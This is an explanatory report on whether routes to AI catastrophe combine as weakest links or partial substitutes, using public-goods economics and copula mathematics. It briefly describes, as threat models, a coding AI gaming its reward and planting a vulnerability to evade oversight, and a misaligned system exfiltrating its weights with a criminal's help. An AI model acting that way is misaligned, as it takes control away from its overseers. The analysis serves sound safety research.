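# Whether the Routes to AI Catastrophe Combine as Strict Weakest Links or as Partial Substitutes

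## What are the routes to AI catastrophe, and what does it mean for them to combine?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe in several ways. A system might pursue aims that its developers did not intend. People might cause great harm or seize power using a system that does exactly what they ask. Companies and governments, under pressure from one another, might drift into a disaster that none of them chose and for which no single one is at fault. Writers on AI safety call these misalignment, misuse and structural risk. Each is a *route*, a way AI could cause a catastrophe without the others.

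Different people work to block each route. Some researchers train and monitor models so that they do what their developers intend, security teams keep dangerous capabilities away from malicious users, and regulators and diplomats try to change the incentives. Money and skilled people are scarce, so it matters how protection on the different routes combines. If overall protection depends only on the least protected route, more work on a better-protected one achieves nothing. If strong protection on one route partly makes up for weak protection on another, that work still helps.

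### The three routes

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give a detailed version of this division in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort risks by the kind of countermeasure that would work, which depends mostly on who, if anyone, has bad intent.

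In misuse, the harm comes from the user. Shah and colleagues give the example of a hacker who gets an AI system to help with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The system gives one person expertise and something like a large workforce, so the hacker no longer needs to recruit accomplices. They define misuse as harm against the developer's intent. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning because it excludes a developer who uses its own system to seize power, and such a developer belongs on the misuse route too.

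With misalignment, the AI system itself is the adversary. Shah and colleagues describe a system that writes code and is rewarded in training according to how many of its proposed changes are deployed. It learns to aim for deployment, which for a while looks the same as aiming to write good code. As its developers gain confidence in it, they give it more permissions and watch it less. It then deploys a change containing a vulnerability that lets it deploy later code without oversight. This is not yet a catastrophe, but it shows the mechanism behind the risk that worries Shah and colleagues most, in which a powerful system hides its aims from its overseers and deliberately disempowers people to achieve them.

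Structural risk has no adversary, and Shah and colleagues reserve the term for harms that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. One example is a gradual loss of control, in which AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that competition can drive this process by pushing companies and armed forces to hand decisions to AI systems even when this is in no one's interest. A company that insists on human review may lose ground to a rival that doesn't, and so drop the review too.

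Shah and colleagues also list a fourth area, mistakes, where a system causes harm without knowing that it will. They set it aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should make severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment. They also leave out structural risk, which they regard as a much bigger category that a developer can do little about alone, because the remedies often require new norms or institutions.

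The routes differ by cause, but all three can lead to the same outcome. Humanity might lose control of AI because somebody deliberately set a system loose, because a system escaped control against everyone's wishes, or because people gradually handed over control. Shah and colleagues classify these cases as misuse, misalignment and structural risk respectively. Real events may also mix causes. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In such cases, Shah and colleagues would mainly apply the countermeasures for each area involved, though they allow that some combinations may need their own.

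### Three locks on one door, or one lock on each of three doors

Each route can produce a catastrophe by itself, so avoiding catastrophe requires blocking all of them. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could help terrorists design and spread a new pathogen. This could happen even if the AI system were perfectly aligned and governments had negotiated an excellent treaty against racing.

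People often describe safety as "defence in depth", and it is easy to carry over from that phrase the idea that several protections back one another up. They do so when they stand in the way of the same danger. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, analyse this case. They picture three layers between humanity and any given risk. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from reaching global scale, and resilience keeps enough people alive and able to rebuild if it does. Let *c* be the probability that the risk gets past prevention, *g* the probability that it then gets past response, and *e* the probability that it then gets past resilience. The probability of extinction from that risk is

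p = c × g × e.

The risk has to get through every layer, so a strong layer can compensate for a weak one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid. Once it has caused a catastrophe, people can probably do little to stop the catastrophe from becoming global, so *g* is close to 1 and the response layer is nearly useless. But if prevention and resilience each fail one time in ten, p is about 0.1 × 1 × 0.1, or 1%. The risk is higher than it would be with an effective response, but prevention and resilience still reduce it.

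If misuse were certain to end in catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be zero, whatever anyone had achieved on misalignment. This is because any one route is enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas layers of defense must all fail before a danger gets through.

Both structures occur in AI safety, because the routes combine as weakest links while the defences along a single route can partly substitute for each other. Shah and colleagues propose two defences against misalignment: train the model so that it does not acquire bad aims, and in case that fails, restrict its access and monitor what it does. Suppose, for illustration, that training fails with probability 0.2 and that the controls then fail with probability 0.5. The probability of catastrophe by this route is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If better training halved its own failure probability to 0.1, the controls could fail every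 time and the probability of catastrophe would still be 0.1. Controls cannot fully replace training, however, because Shah and colleagues expect earlier AI systems to help align later ones, and a misaligned model that is merely contained will not try its best at that job.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues analyse how to divide resources between layers for one risk, or one basket of risks. They state that they do not cover how to divide resources between different risks or model interactions between risks. Both omissions bear directly on the routes to AI catastrophe.

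### Strength, overall survival and return

Three quantities make the question precise. The *strength* of a route is the probability that it does not lead to catastrophe. *Overall survival* is the probability that no route does. The *return* on a route is the gain in overall survival from a small gain in that route's strength. Return does not account for cost, which funders have to consider separately because the same gain in strength may cost far more on one route than on another.

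Suppose the chance of surviving a strong route is 0.9, the chance of surviving a weak one is 0.6, and the third route is perfectly safe. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Overall survival cannot be higher than 0.6, because the weak route alone ruins four futures in ten. How far below 0.6 it falls depends on the *overlap*, the extent to which the two routes would ruin the same futures. If the two dangers are independent, overall survival is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

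If further work raises the strong route from 0.9 to 0.95 and the strengths multiply, overall survival rises from 0.54 to 0.57, a gain of three percentage points. Raising the weak route by the same amount would bring overall survival to 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, a gain of four and a half points. Extra strength therefore helps more on the weak route, though it still helps on the strong one. In the weakest-link form, the weakest route alone sets the total, so overall survival stays at 0.6 however strong the other route becomes.

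### Two meanings of "offset"

When someone claims that progress on one route offsets weakness on another, they may mean either of two things.

People who call the routes partial substitutes may mean that extra protection on a well-protected route still improves overall safety, as it does when the strengths of protection multiply. The weak route stays as weak as it was, but the risk from the other routes falls.

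Or they may mean that the work itself changes the weak route. This is a *spillover*, and it can help or harm. Shah and colleagues expect alignment research to help with structural risk, because if developers learn to align models to any target they choose, regulators could hold models to loosely worded standards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they hold that alignment approaches without this side effect are possible in principle. For example, a system that faithfully carries out its user's wishes is also more useful to a user who wishes harm. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a case from outside AI in which one measure both helps and harms. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment, but might also hinder people planning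 an attack.

The two meanings can give opposite answers. Suppose again that work raises the strong route from 0.9 to 0.95 and may also move the weak route by four points in either direction.

| Weak route after the work | Overall survival if only the weakest route counts (0.60 before) | Overall survival if strengths multiply (0.54 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, no spillover | 0.60 | 0.570 |
| 0.64, helpful spillover | 0.64 | 0.608 |
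| 0.56, harmful spillover | 0.56 | 0.532 |

In the middle column, the five points gained on the strong route never count, yet the work is well worth doing if the spillover is helpful. In the right-hand column, the strong route's gain always counts, yet the work does net damage if the spillover is harmful, because a loss of little more than three points on the weak route cancels the five-point gain. So when protection against misuse is poor, judging whether more alignment work is a good idea requires knowing how that work affects misuse as well as how the strengths combine.

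### A dispute that people already have

People choosing what to work on in AI safety have met this problem in practice. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that university research makes AI safety less neglected than the usual headcounts suggest. One commenter added that a large total can hide gaps, and that whether a gap matters depends on the other work around it. Some subareas can substitute for each other, and the commenter gave debate and amplification as an example. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. In amplification, AI assistants help a person evaluate work too difficult to evaluate alone. If one is neglected, the other may be enough. The commenter thought alignment and robustness (reliable behaviour on unfamiliar or hostile inputs) were complements, "so we probably need to solve both".

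The comment gives examples but no evidence, and it concerns branches of technical research, which do not correspond exactly to routes. Still, the examples fit the distinction between layers and routes. Debate and amplification serve the same purpose on the misalignment route. Robustness also matters on the misuse route, because malicious users try to break a model's safeguards with hostile inputs, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list it among the techniques that seem essential for preventing a misuse catastrophe with aligned AGI. It is therefore less surprising that a surplus of alignment cannot replace robustness.

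If the effects of different causes add, it makes sense to fund whichever does the most good per dollar. *When causes multiply* (D_M_x, 2018) argues that if the effects multiply, funders should divide money between the causes in proportion to how strongly each responds to extra investment, so a cause can deserve a share even if it isn't the best one.

Another participant went further and could easily imagine that great progress on reward engineering without matching progress on inner alignment "could hurt us". Reward engineering is the work of specifying what a system gets rewarded for in training, and inner alignment concerns whether the system comes to pursue what the rewards were meant to teach. On this view, a surplus in one area may make the situation worse, rather than just being useless while its complement lags. If this claim about spillover is right, there is a reason to hold back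 on the stronger area even where strengths multiply.

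## How do the weakest-link, weaker-link and additive forms differ?

The Forum commenter who called alignment and robustness complements offered no formula. Economists who study public goods have had formulas for this kind of question since the 1980s. A public good, such as a sea wall, benefits everyone in an area, whoever provides it. Often many people or countries contribute to it separately, and the protection everyone gets depends on the rule that combines their contributions into a total.

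### The lowest dyke

The additive form is the simplest. It sums the contributions, so a unit of effort has the same effect wherever it comes from. This form suits cuts in carbon dioxide, because a tonne does the same to the climate whichever country emits it.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link form with a low-lying island called Anarchia, as Brooks recounts in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and once the sea rises over the lowest dyke, it covers the whole island. Adding up the heights of the dykes therefore gives the wrong measure of protection, because dykes of three metres, three metres and one metre protect everyone only as well as three dykes of one metre. Later writers added other examples, such as a convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest ship.

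Brooks thinks the island is a poor example of the weakest-link form, because a nervous islander can build a dyke around all of his land, including the side that faces his neighbour. Suppose two people share a square island, split into west and east halves. Each has a coast as long as two sides of the square, and a wall down the middle adds the length of a third. The nervous islander pays 50% more for each metre of height, but his safety no longer depends on what his neighbour builds. The lowest dyke determines everyone's safety only if a breach anywhere floods the whole island.

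That condition holds almost by definition for the routes to AI catastrophe. A failure counts against a route's strength only if it ends in catastrophe, so a measure that confines failures, as the inner wall does, already counts as greater strength on that route. If governments learned to contain an engineered outbreak before it spread, the misuse route would be stronger, but the rule that combines it with the other routes would stay the same.

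### Weaker links

Hirshleifer's minimum is an extreme case. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that problems between countries rarely fit it and that less strict forms, which Richard Cornes had set out in 1993, may describe them better. Even on the island, they note, uneven ground could make a dyke higher than the lowest one useful to its builder. In a *weaker-link* good, contributions above the minimum still count, but the smallest contribution has the largest marginal effect, the second smallest has the next largest, and so on.

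In one example of the weaker-link form, two countries can each contribute zero, one or two units. If one country gives one unit and the other gives nothing, the benefit is 2. A first unit from the country that gave nothing would raise the benefit to 4, while a second unit from the contributing country would raise it only to 3. Under a strict minimum, the contributing country's units would add no benefit until the other country gave something.

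In a second version of the example, returns diminish faster. The leader's first unit brings a benefit of 3. A matching unit from the laggard would raise that to 4, while a second unit from the leader would instead raise it to 3.5. Both gains are half as large as before, but the leader's extra unit is still worth half as much as the laggard's.

Keeping out invasive species is a standard example of a weaker-link good. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, models prevention by two regions that lack full information about costs. Extra effort by the region already doing more still brings benefits, but these shrink as the gap widens. This might happen, for example, when two neighbouring regions inspect cargo for a foreign beetle that will spread to both if it gets into either. Tighter inspection at the stricter port still stops beetles that would have entered there. As that port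 improves, though, a growing share of the beetles that still get in come through the lax port, where its inspections can't stop them.

Economists disagree even on this example. *Biological Invasion Risks and the Public Good* classes the exclusion and control of invasive species as a strict weakest-link good, so society's well-being depends on the least effective provider. *Spatial Externalities with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Atallah 2024) agrees with Burnett and treats control by neighbouring landowners as weaker-link. The stricter port should stop improving its inspections under a strict minimum, but it may have good reason to continue under the weaker-link form. A funder with one strong route and one weak one faces the same choice about the strong one.

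### One formula for the whole range

Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, work with a formula that contains the strict minimum, the plain sum and everything between them. Economists call it the constant-elasticity form. Applied to routes, it reads

S = (Σ aᵢ sᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Here S is the total, sᵢ is the strength of route *i*, and aᵢ is a positive weight for how much that route matters. The weights add up to 1, and Σ means "add over all the routes". The exponent ρ (rho) can be any number up to 1, with zero as a special case. The formula raises each strength to the power ρ, takes the weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ.

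The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily strength on one route replaces strength on another, and it is easier to interpret than ρ. When σ is 0.5, for example, a small gain on one route is worth a quarter as much as the same gain on a route half as strong.

Each of the familiar forms comes from a particular value of ρ.

**Weighted average (ρ = 1, σ infinite).** The powers disappear, leaving the additive form S = Σ aᵢ sᵢ. A point gained on one route fully makes up for a point lost on another of equal weight.

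**Weighted geometric mean (ρ approaching 0, σ = 1).** The formula would divide by zero at ρ = 0, but it has a limit there. When ρ is tiny, sᵢ^ρ is close to 1 + ρ ln sᵢ, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since the weights add to 1, the weighted sum Σ aᵢ sᵢ^ρ is close to 1 + ρ Σ aᵢ ln sᵢ, and its logarithm is close to ρ Σ aᵢ ln sᵢ. Dividing by ρ gives ln S = Σ aᵢ ln sᵢ in the limit, so S is the product of the strengths, each raised to the power of its weight.

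**Minimum (ρ approaching minus infinity, σ = 0).** A negative power turns small numbers into large ones, so the weakest route comes to dominate the sum. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.6 and ρ = −10, the two terms are about 2.9 and 165, and the weaker route supplies 98% of the sum. In the limit, the weakest route supplies the whole sum, S equals the lowest strength, and the weights no longer matter, provided none is zero.

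Cornes and Hartley also study values of ρ above 1, where the largest contribution matters most. Economists call these better-shot goods. As ρ increases, the overall level approaches the largest contribution alone, which is the best-shot case. Arce and Sandler give the example of a vaccine, where the best research effort provides most of the benefit. Routes to catastrophe cannot combine in this way, because excellent protection against misuse does not stop a misaligned system.

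### What a gain on the strong route is worth

To find the return on a route, differentiate S with respect to that route's strength. Write Q for the weighted sum inside the brackets, so that S = Q^(1/ρ). The chain rule gives

∂S/∂sᵢ = (1/ρ) Q^(1/ρ − 1) × aᵢ ρ sᵢ^(ρ − 1).

The two ρ's cancel, and Q^(1/ρ − 1) equals S^(1 − ρ). Since 1 − ρ = 1/σ, this simplifies to

∂S/∂sᵢ = aᵢ (S/sᵢ)^(1/σ).

Now divide the strong route's return by the weak route's. S cancels, and with equal weights so do the weights, which leaves

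relative return = (s_weak / s_strong)^(1/σ).

The strengths of other routes also cancel, so they don't affect the comparison between two routes. For strengths of 0.9 and 0.6, the formulas give the following results.

| σ | ρ | Total S | Return on the strong route | Return on the weak route | Strong relative to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinity (additive) | 1 | 0.750 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 0 | 0.735 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
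| 0.5 | −1 | 0.720 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | −3 | 0.693 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 0 (weakest link) | minus infinity | 0.600 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The totals in the first four rows range only from 0.69 to 0.75, while the relative return falls from 1 to 0.20. Two people could therefore nearly agree on how safe the world is and still disagree by a factor of five about the relative return to further work on the strong route.

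Equal weights are a reasonable starting point for routes that lead to the same catastrophe, because if the dangers are independent, swapping which route is at 0.9 and which is at 0.6 doesn't change overall survival. Unequal weights would multiply the relative return by a_strong/a_weak. If the strong route had a weight of 0.6 and the weak one 0.4, an equal gain on either route would be worth the same at σ = 1, because 1.5 × (0.6/0.9) = 1.

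Each total S in the table is a kind of average of the routes' values, not a probability of survival. An average lies between the lowest and highest values, so every total above the bottom row exceeds the weak route's 0.6, which overall survival cannot do. Converting S to a probability of survival requires rescaling it. At σ = 1 with two equally weighted routes, this only takes squaring the total, and 0.735 squared is 0.54, the product of 0.9 and 0.6.

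Rescaling changes the total and both returns but not the relative return. Suppose T = f(S), where f is any smooth increasing function. By the chain rule, the return to T on each route is the return to S times f′(S), the slope of f. The slope is the same for both routes, so it cancels in the ratio. Squaring raises the strong route's return from 0.41 to 0.6 and the weak route's from 0.61 to 0.9, but their ratio is still 0.67. Arce and Sandler's two examples rank every combination of contributions in the same order, so one is a rescaling of the other.

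A funder can therefore use the relative return to see which of two routes gains more from an equal improvement, even if nobody knows how to scale the total. The relative return does not show whether either improvement is large enough to be worth making, or account for what each one costs.

Rescaling the strengths is different, because it changes σ. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the product form becomes additive once strength is measured in logarithms. Under the product form, a gain of one *per cent* raises the product by the same amount on either route (0.909 × 0.6 and 0.9 × 0.606 both equal 0.5454), but a gain of one percentage *point* raises it more on the weaker route. Two people who disagree about how well the routes substitute for each other may therefore be measuring gains in different units. The values of σ in the table assume that strength is a probability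 and that gains are in percentage points.

### The test of a route at zero

One way to narrow down σ is to consider a route with zero strength, meaning one that is certain to lead to catastrophe. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so as one route's strength approaches zero, its term in the sum grows without limit and S falls to zero, however strong the other routes are. Cornes and Hartley accordingly set the total to zero whenever one contribution is zero and ρ is negative. At σ = 1 the total is a product, so a single zero also makes it zero.

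When σ is above 1, a route at zero adds nothing to the total but doesn't reduce it to zero. For example, with σ = 2 (so ρ = 0.5), equal weights and strengths of 0.9 and 0, the total is (0.5 × √0.9)² = 0.225.

Any one route is enough to cause a catastrophe, so if the formula describes these routes, σ cannot exceed 1. This rules out the additive form and everything between it and the product form. For the remaining values of σ, if the routes have equal weights, a gain on a route at 0.9 is worth at most two thirds of an equal gain on a route at 0.6.

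The qualification about the formula matters because a constant σ extends the test's result at zero to every other level of strength, and real combinations may not have a constant σ. If two routes never ruin the same futures, their risks add up, and a small gain is worth the same on either route, although a route at zero would still doom everyone. The test is therefore very informative about routes that are close to hopeless, but its result for routes at 0.9 and 0.6 depends on the assumption that σ stays the same in between.

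### Why "weaker-link" is not one formula

With equal weights, every σ above 0 and below infinity fits Arce and Sandler's definition of a weaker-link form, because the weaker of two routes always has the larger return. At σ = 0.25, a gain on the strong route is worth a fifth of the same gain on the weak one, so most funders would abandon the strong route. At σ = 10, it is worth 96% as much, so the difference would barely affect their choice.

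Weaker-link goods also differ in what happens when one contribution is zero. In Arce and Sandler's example, a single unit from one country brings a benefit of 2 even though the other country gives nothing, which requires σ above 1 within the constant-elasticity form. Cornes and Hartley also get a weaker-link good by making ρ negative, but there a single zero makes the total zero. Calling two routes weaker links therefore doesn't specify whether one can survive the complete failure of the other.

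Some weaker-link forms fall outside the constant-elasticity family. Arce and Sandler note that economists use competing formulas, and partly for that reason work with numerical examples. Cornes and Hartley give a more general version in which each contributor has its own exponent, so the relative return depends on how high the strengths are as well as on their ratio. Strengths of 0.9 and 0.6 may therefore give a different relative return from 0.6 and 0.4, although the ratio is the same.

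One simple rule, based on ranking, sets the total at three quarters of the lowest strength plus one quarter of the highest. A gain on the stronger route is then always worth a third of the same gain on the weaker one, whether the strengths are 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.61 and 0.6. The constant-elasticity form with a σ of about 0.37 also gives one third at 0.9 and 0.6, but it gives about 0.96 at 0.61 and 0.6 because the two routes are nearly equal. Evidence from a single pair of strengths is therefore not enough to distinguish the two formulas.

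### From contributors to routes

The economists who developed these forms mostly wanted to know how contributors behave. Cornes and Hartley show that under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by giving more than the smallest contribution. Any shared level of giving can then persist, from zero up to the level the least eager contributor would choose.

Arce and Sandler add a cost of 2 per unit to their examples and ask what two self-interested countries would do. With the faster-diminishing benefits, each country would gain 4 if both gave two units, but either could then raise its own gain to 4.5 by cutting its contribution to one unit. In equilibrium, one country gives one unit and gains 1, while the other gives nothing and gains 3. Payments between countries may help. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, find that cooperation between unlike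 countries fails without such payments, but that well-designed payments can make even an agreement including every country stable.

These results do not carry over to the routes, because routes do not make choices and so cannot free-ride on one another. A single funder dividing money between misuse and alignment can therefore spend it wherever the return per dollar is highest. Incentives matter again when different companies and governments guard the routes, but they affect how strongly each route is guarded without changing the rule that combines those strengths.

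The mathematics of that rule does carry over, including the limits, the returns and the test at zero, because none of it depends on who or what supplies the inputs. One difference is that we can always build a dyke higher, whereas a route's strength cannot exceed 1, so a route at 0.99 can gain at most 0.01.

The routes also differ from dykes in that work on one can affect another, whereas raising one dyke does not lower the next. If work on the strong route weakens the weak one, it raises the total only when the weak route's loss, as a share of the strong route's gain, is less than the strong route's return divided by the weak route's. At σ = 1, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.6, a one-point gain on the strong route helps only if the weak route loses less than two thirds of a point. At σ = 0.25 the limit is a fifth of a point, and in the weakest-link form any loss on the weak route makes the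 work harmful.

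## What does probability theory say about routes that can each cause catastrophe?

The constant-elasticity formula does not determine σ, so funders could disagree about its value. But because overall survival is a probability, the laws of probability limit how it can depend on the strengths of the routes. They also connect the return on a route to how often two routes would ruin the same future.

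### The futures that extra work saves

Out of a hundred equally likely futures, the strong route would end in catastrophe in ten and the weak route in forty, which gives the strengths of 0.9 and 0.6 used so far. This example leaves out the third route for now.

The benefit of removing the strong route's risk completely depends on how much the two sets of ruined futures overlap. If the strong route's ten and the weak route's forty are all different, overall survival rises by ten points, from 0.50 to 0.60. If the two dangers are independent, the weak route also ruins four of the strong route's ten, so removing the strong route's risk saves six futures. If all ten are among the forty, it saves none, because the weak route still ruins them all.

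The same counting works for smaller improvements. Let D be the set of futures in which some piece of work stops the strong route from leading to catastrophe, and let B be the set that at least one other route would ruin. The work raises the strong route's strength by P(D), the probability of D. Overall survival rises by less, because any future in both sets stays ruined:

gain = P(D) − P(D and B).

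Dividing by P(D) gives the return:

return = 1 − P(B | D).

Here P(B | D) is the overlap, the share of the futures in D, those the extra work would save from this route, that another route would ruin anyway. The return on a route is one minus this overlap. This holds whether or not the routes are independent and doesn't depend on a particular formula, but it assumes that the work leaves the other routes unchanged. Any effect on the other routes adds a separate gain or loss.

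A third route can only make B larger. If the other two routes have strengths of 0.6 and 0.8 and all the dangers are independent, both hold in 48% of futures, so the return on the strong route falls from 0.6 to 0.48.

The return depends on how many of the futures a project saves would also be ruined by the weak route, not on the overlap across all the futures the strong route would ruin. In the independent case, the weak route would ruin four of the strong route's ten. A project that saves five of the ten raises the strong route from 0.9 to 0.95. If all five come from the six that the weak route would not ruin, the return is 1. If the project saves the four that the weak route would also ruin and only one of the others, the return is 0.2. An alignment technique that only careful developers would adopt might be an example of the first kind, since it helps in futures where careful developers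 are in the lead, and they may guard well against misuse too.

Whether a catastrophe would have happened "anyway" also depends on the period considered. Suppose criminals would cause a catastrophe with AI in one year, and a misaligned system would have caused one ten years later. Stopping the criminals would delay catastrophe by ten years, which most people would value a great deal, but it wouldn't improve the chance of avoiding catastrophe over a period that includes both dates. Anyone estimating an overlap therefore has to choose a period first, and a longer one will usually give a larger overlap, because the other routes have more time to cause a catastrophe.

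### The range that the strengths allow

The strengths alone do not fix overall survival, but they do confine it. Surviving every route includes surviving the weakest, so overall survival cannot exceed the lowest strength. At the other end, the ruined futures are most numerous when no two routes ruin the same one, and then the failure chances simply add. For two routes, the limits are

max(s₁ + s₂ − 1, 0) ≤ S ≤ min(s₁, s₂).

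Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. *The importance of being the upper bound in the bivariate family* (Cuadras, 2006) traces them to papers by Hoeffding in 1940 and Fréchet in 1951. The zero on the left applies when the failure chances add up to more than one. If two routes fail in 96% and 60% of futures, both must fail in at least 56%, because the first route fails in all but 4% of futures.

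With strengths of 0.9 and 0.6, the overall chance of survival can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.60. The width of that range, 0.10, equals the stronger route's chance of failure, as it does for any two routes whose failure chances add up to no more than one.

The lower bound, the independent case and the upper bound correspond to the three forms from economics. At the lower bound S = s₁ + s₂ − 1, so a point gained on either route adds a point to the total, which is the additive form. Independence gives the product form, and the upper bound is the weakest-link form. Each case is a copula, a function that takes the separate probabilities of two events and returns the probability of both. RDocumentation's *The Fréchet–Hoeffding Upper-Bound Copula* explains that the upper bound represents perfect positive dependence and the lower bound perfect negative dependence. People who disagree about whether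 the routes are weakest links or partial substitutes are therefore disagreeing about which copula applies.

The three cases are easier to picture if each future has a difficulty score, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the weakest-link case, one score governs both routes. The weak route fails in every future that scores above 0.6 and the strong route in every future above 0.9, so strengthening the strong route from 0.9 to 0.95 prevents its failure only in futures where the weak route still fails. In the product case, each route has its own score, and the two scores are independent. In the additive case, the routes fail at opposite ends of a single scale, the strong route above 0.9 and the weak one below 0.4. That could happen if one danger arose only in a world where a few companies controlled AI and the other only in a world where anyone could run it.

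Life insurers face a version of this problem. A first-to-die policy on a couple pays out when the first of them dies, so the chance that it has not yet paid is the chance that both are still alive. Koike (2025) explains that pricing such a policy requires modelling each lifetime and how the two depend on each other. Actuaries traditionally multiplied the two survival chances. Carrière and Chan (1986), in *The Bounds of Bivariate Distributions That Limit the Value of Last-Survivor Annuities*, object that the lives of people who buy joint cover are usually associated in some way. If one partner has a 0.9 chance of living another twenty years and the other has 0.6, multiplying gives a 0.54 chance that both do. If their lifetimes are positively associated, as is usual, the true figure would be between 0.54 and 0.60.

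Insurers also sell second-to-die policies, which pay out at the last death, and dependence has the opposite effect on these. The chance that both partners live and the chance that at least one does always add up to the sum of their separate chances, here 1.5. If positive dependence raises the first from 0.54 to 0.60, it lowers the second from 0.96 to 0.90. Routes resemble first-to-die policies, and the layers of defence along a single route resemble second-to-die policies. When failures tend to coincide, layers therefore protect less well, and routes taken together are less dangerous, than if failures were independent. The same dependence may also remove a funder's case for more work on the strong route.

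### From an average to a probability

When the strengths differ, every constant-elasticity average except the minimum exceeds the upper bound. If misalignment has a strength of 1 (perfectly safe), misuse has a strength of 0.6, and there are no other routes to catastrophe, overall survival must be exactly 0.6. An equally weighted arithmetic mean gives 0.8 and a geometric mean gives 0.77, as though perfect alignment prevented some of the misuse.

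This requirement also shows how to repair the formula. Let M be the equally weighted constant-elasticity average, and write θ (theta) for −ρ, so that

M = ((s₁^−θ + s₂^−θ)/2)^(−1/θ).

The repair is a rescaling that turns M into *s* whenever one route is at 1 and the other at *s*. In that case M^−θ = (1 + s^−θ)/2, and rearranging gives s^−θ = 2M^−θ − 1. Applying the same rescaling to every value of M, and noting that 2M^−θ is just s₁^−θ + s₂^−θ, gives

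S = (s₁^−θ + s₂^−θ − 1)^(−1/θ), with σ = 1/(1 + θ).

This is the Clayton copula, named after the statistician David Clayton, who used it in 1978 to study diseases that run in families. It stays within the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. At θ = −1 it reduces to the additive form, s₁ + s₂ − 1. As θ approaches 0 it becomes the product, and as θ goes to infinity it becomes the minimum. When θ is negative and the expression in brackets is also negative, S is set to zero.

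That last rule allows σ above 1 here, although the test of a route at zero excluded it for the averaging formula. With θ = −1, for example, a route at zero leaves s₂ − 1, which cannot be positive, so the chance of survival is zero. The repair also requires equal weights. If one route counted for more than the other, strengths of 1 and 0.6 would give a different average from 0.6 and 1, and no single rescaling could turn both averages into 0.6.

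Differentiating the Clayton formula gives almost the same return as before:

∂S/∂sᵢ = (S/sᵢ)^(1/σ).

With the weight removed, S is a probability, so the result for a small improvement on route *i* is one minus the overlap. The relative return of the two routes is still (s_weak / s_strong)^(1/σ), because rescaling doesn't affect it.

In the insured-couple example, if spouses' lifetimes follow the Clayton formula, a woman whose husband died at 70 has 1/σ times the death rate of a woman the same age whose husband lived past 70. The ratio is the same whatever ages one picks for the wife and husband. A σ of 0.5 therefore means a doubled death rate, and a σ of 0.25 means a fourfold one. For AI, the equivalent question is how much more likely a misuse catastrophe is in futures where misalignment would also have led to one.

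### What the form changes, and for which route

The figures below were calculated for this report with the Clayton formula, using illustrative strengths of 0.9 and 0.6, and do not come from a published source. The third column is the share of the strong route's failures in which the weak route would have caused catastrophe anyway.

| σ | Overall survival | Overlap, all strong-route failures | Return on the strong route | Return on the weak route |
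|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinity (additive) | 0.50 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (product) | 0.54 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 63% | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 85% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 0 (weakest link) | 0.60 | 100% | 0 | 1 |

In the rows for 0.5 and 0.25, the overlap and the strong route's return do not add up to exactly one, because the overlap covers all ten futures that the strong route would ruin, while the return covers only the first few that a small improvement would save.

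As σ falls, the return on the strong route falls from 1 to 0, while the return on the weak route never drops below 0.88. The weak route ruins forty futures, which can include all ten that the strong route ruins. Because the two routes can share at most ten failures, the weak route alone causes at least thirty. Removing the weak route's risk entirely therefore gains between 30 and 40 points under any form, whereas removing the strong route's risk gains between 0 and 10.

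A funder who plans to work on the weak route can therefore largely ignore the dispute about forms, but one deciding whether to keep working on the strong route needs to know σ.

The return on improving the weak route dips in the middle of the table and then recovers. At a low σ, the futures in which both routes would cause catastrophe are mostly the hardest ones for the weak route. A small improvement makes that route safe only in borderline cases, where the strong route is usually safe already.

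All this depends on a real gap between the routes' strengths. If two routes both have a strength of 0.8 and would ruin the same twenty futures, a funder gains nothing by improving only one, and the choice of functional form matters equally for both.

### Do small risks simply add?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's long-term future, that a larger risk deserves more than its proportional share of attention, and that correlation between the risks strengthens this effect. In the running example, the 40% risk is four times the size of the 10% risk. If the two never coincide, removing the larger one reduces the total risk by four times as much as removing the smaller. If they are independent, the reductions are 36 and 6 percentage points, a ratio of six. If the smaller risk lies wholly inside the larger, the reductions are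 30 and 0 points.

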